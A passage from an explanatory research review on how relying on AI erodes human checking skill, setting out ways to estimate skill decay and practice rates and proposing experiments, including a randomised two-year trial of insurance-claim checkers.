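*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* explains how to estimate its decay and adaptation rates from repeated tasks. In each period, the researcher records the share of tasks handed to the AI and scores the tasks that people did alone. Because people may keep the easy tasks for themselves, the paper recommends randomly assigning some tasks to be done without AI.

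The paper illustrates the calculation with invented data for four periods. Reliance rises from 0.20 to 0.38, skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the estimated decay rate is 2.38 times the practice rate. But the calculation treats each period as one unit of the model's time, which sets the practice rate to 1 per period instead of estimating it. A practice rate of 0.1 fits the same data slightly better, and it makes the decay rate 10.7 times the practice rate and moves the saddle from a reliance of 0.096 to 0.023. Including periods in which people hand over nothing would make it possible to estimate the practice rate, because only practice affects skill in those periods.

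The same approach, changing one process while holding the others still, works for the full loop.

| Quantity | Experiment | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Unaided tests with planted errors and clean cases | Planted errors that are easier than real ones |
| α and β | Three months of accepting every answer, then three of unaided work, with monthly tests | Practice elsewhere in the job |
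| *h* and the shape of the response | Extra errors planted in randomly chosen weeks, with logs of which cases reviewers work through | Reviewers who learn to expect the planted errors |
| *u*, *k* and *m* | Copies of a model retrained on verdicts of known quality | Copies that all start with the same error rate |
| *w* | An audit of outputs approved six months earlier, counting the errors that someone had already reported | Errors that the auditors miss too |

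With the worked model's rates, skill would fall from 0.64 to 0.47 after three months of accepting everything, or rise to 0.71 after three months of unaided work. If some people start with very little skill, monthly tests would also show whether they improve fastest, as in the worked model, or very slowly at first, as in the delegation model.

Logs of reviewers' checks can settle whether the reliance formula needs its squared terms. If planted errors double the rate of caught errors, the ratio of cases worked through to cases accepted quadruples with the squared terms but only doubles without them. For the team in the snapshot, the share of cases worked through would rise from 47 per cent to 78 per cent with the squared terms, or 64 per cent without them. A few hundred logged cases could distinguish these outcomes if reviewers respond independently, which makes this the least demanding of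 the experiments and the most informative about tipping. The hard part is recognising when someone has worked through a case. The logic-puzzle results suggest that thinking time is a better measure of this than counts of AI use.

Retraining experiments need no reviewers, because researchers can choose what share of the wrong outputs to mark as approved. Suppose they retrain several copies of a model that errs 15 per cent of the time, each with a different share. The initial change in the error rate depends linearly on that share, so the results give only a slope and an intercept, which aren't enough to determine the three rates *u*, *k* and *m*. For example, the illustrative rates used earlier (0.06, 0.54 and 0.18 a month) would produce the same initial changes as rates of 0.087, 0.69 and zero. Adding more copies therefore wouldn't show whether missed errors reinforce themselves. Retraining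 a second model that errs 30 per cent of the time would, since without corrections its error rate would initially rise by 8.0 percentage points a month under the first set of rates and by 6.1 under the second.

If several reviewers vote on each output, the experimenter has to vary the quality of the whole group's verdicts, because the data can't identify one reviewer's effect on the model. *Knowing What You Know* found that removing one reviewer rarely changes the majority label.

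### Tests across a whole workforce

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* proposes tests that need no experiment. The first uses *p*, the speed of skill change relative to habit change, which a researcher can measure as

p = 0.69 × (how long habits persist) / (half-life of unpractised skill)

Retention studies can measure the half-life of skill, and logs of AI use can show how long habits persist. If the two are about equal, *p* is about 0.69. The model predicts a skill difference of (1 − *f*) × *p*/(1 + *p*) between people who currently work alone and people who currently use AI, where *f* is the floor on skill. If *f* is 0 and *p* is 1, the difference is 0.5. A small difference between the groups when habits last for years would count against the model.

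A second test doesn't require an estimate of *p*. If the population has settled, then

difference in skill = variance of skill / [(1 − f) × r(1 − r)]

where *r* is the share of people who use AI. If 40 per cent use it, the floor is zero and skill has a standard deviation of 0.35, the difference should be about 0.5. This holds whatever makes people switch, even if the least skilled are the keenest to use AI. One survey of AI use and unaided skill could check it, or use it to estimate the floor.

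The relation assumes that everyone's skill moves toward the same ceiling and floor at the same speed. Lasting differences in talent would add variance unrelated to practice, as does noise in the tests. If the true difference is 0.09 and each person's score comes from 20 planted errors, the noise alone would raise the predicted difference to 0.14. Gan and Gan's split tests would help here too, because noise in one half of a test is unrelated to noise in the other.

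Neither test can show that a population has two stable states, because skill gaps also arise where there is only one. To check for two, the paper's simulation raises the benefit of AI in steps and then lowers it again, letting people settle at each of 61 levels for about 600 times as long as their skill takes to adapt. At the worked model's decay rate, each step would take 500 years. A company can only make one large push and then let reliance move freely. If the manager also fixes reliance on the way back, even a team that can tip will recover, as in the delegation model.

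### A two-year trial

Gan and Gan suggest rolling out a checking tool to teams in random order and separately assigning extra training to some teams at random. This would show whether the tool reduces unaided skill and whether training prevents the loss. They say their proposed mechanism would look weak if skill held steady despite less practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* lists results that would count against its own mechanism, such as early reliance having no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled. These designs can measure a decline in skill but can't locate a threshold. Locating one requires, as with the gravel pits, comparing similar cases that start in very different states, here people with high and low skill, under identical conditions.

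The trial could use a job such as checking AI-coded insurance claims, where answers are verifiable and checking fills the working day. Researchers would recruit 120 checkers in 24 teams of five and randomly assign the teams to three groups. For eight months, one group would work every claim unaided and the other two would accept whatever the assistant proposed, while separate staff checked the real claims. For the next 16 months, everyone would have the same assistant and choose how much to check, except that one of the two groups that had accepted everything would spend three of those months working unaided.

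The assistant must not change during the trial. With the worked model's rates and *h* = 0.10, a team whose verdicts retrain the assistant would tip only if its skill fell below about 0.006, and no trial could lower people's skill that far. If the assistant's error rate stays at 14.75 per cent, the boundary is at a skill of 0.36. The table shows what the two versions of the reliance formula predict for people who start the trial with a skill of 0.64.

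| Group | Skill after 8 months | After 24 months, with squares (two stable states) | After 24 months, without squares (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Accepted everything | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Accepted everything, then three months unaided | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A recovery in the second group without help would count against tipping. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 0.64 to about 0.16, whereas it would shrink only to 0.51 if there are two stable states. If skill varies between people with a standard deviation of about 0.15 and each test contains 60 planted errors, the trial would measure this gap to within about ±0.08, or ±0.10 if a third of the checkers left. Either margin is small enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

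The third group guards against a false positive, since the second group may stay at a low level because its members are slow to relearn. If the third group climbs to about 0.6 and stays there under the same conditions, slow learning is not the explanation. If it doesn't climb even while working unaided, the trial has measured a low practice rate and provides little evidence about thresholds.

The group that works unaided provides a comparison that some long studies lack. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. Nobody worked without AI throughout, so the decline might have had another cause. The trial should also pay people for correct answers and test them some days after they last used the assistant, because Liu and colleagues found that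 people gave up more easily right after losing AI help.

A recovery would rule out a threshold only within the range of skill that the trial covered. If *h* were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the boundary would be at a skill of 0.06, and the second group would recover even though a threshold existed. Researchers could avoid this by first estimating *h* from checking logs and then choosing the assistant's error rate based on that estimate. If the error rate is one and a half times *h*, and skill builds twice as fast as it fades, the boundary is at a skill of one third, and eight months of accepting everything is enough to bring a reviewer's skill below it.
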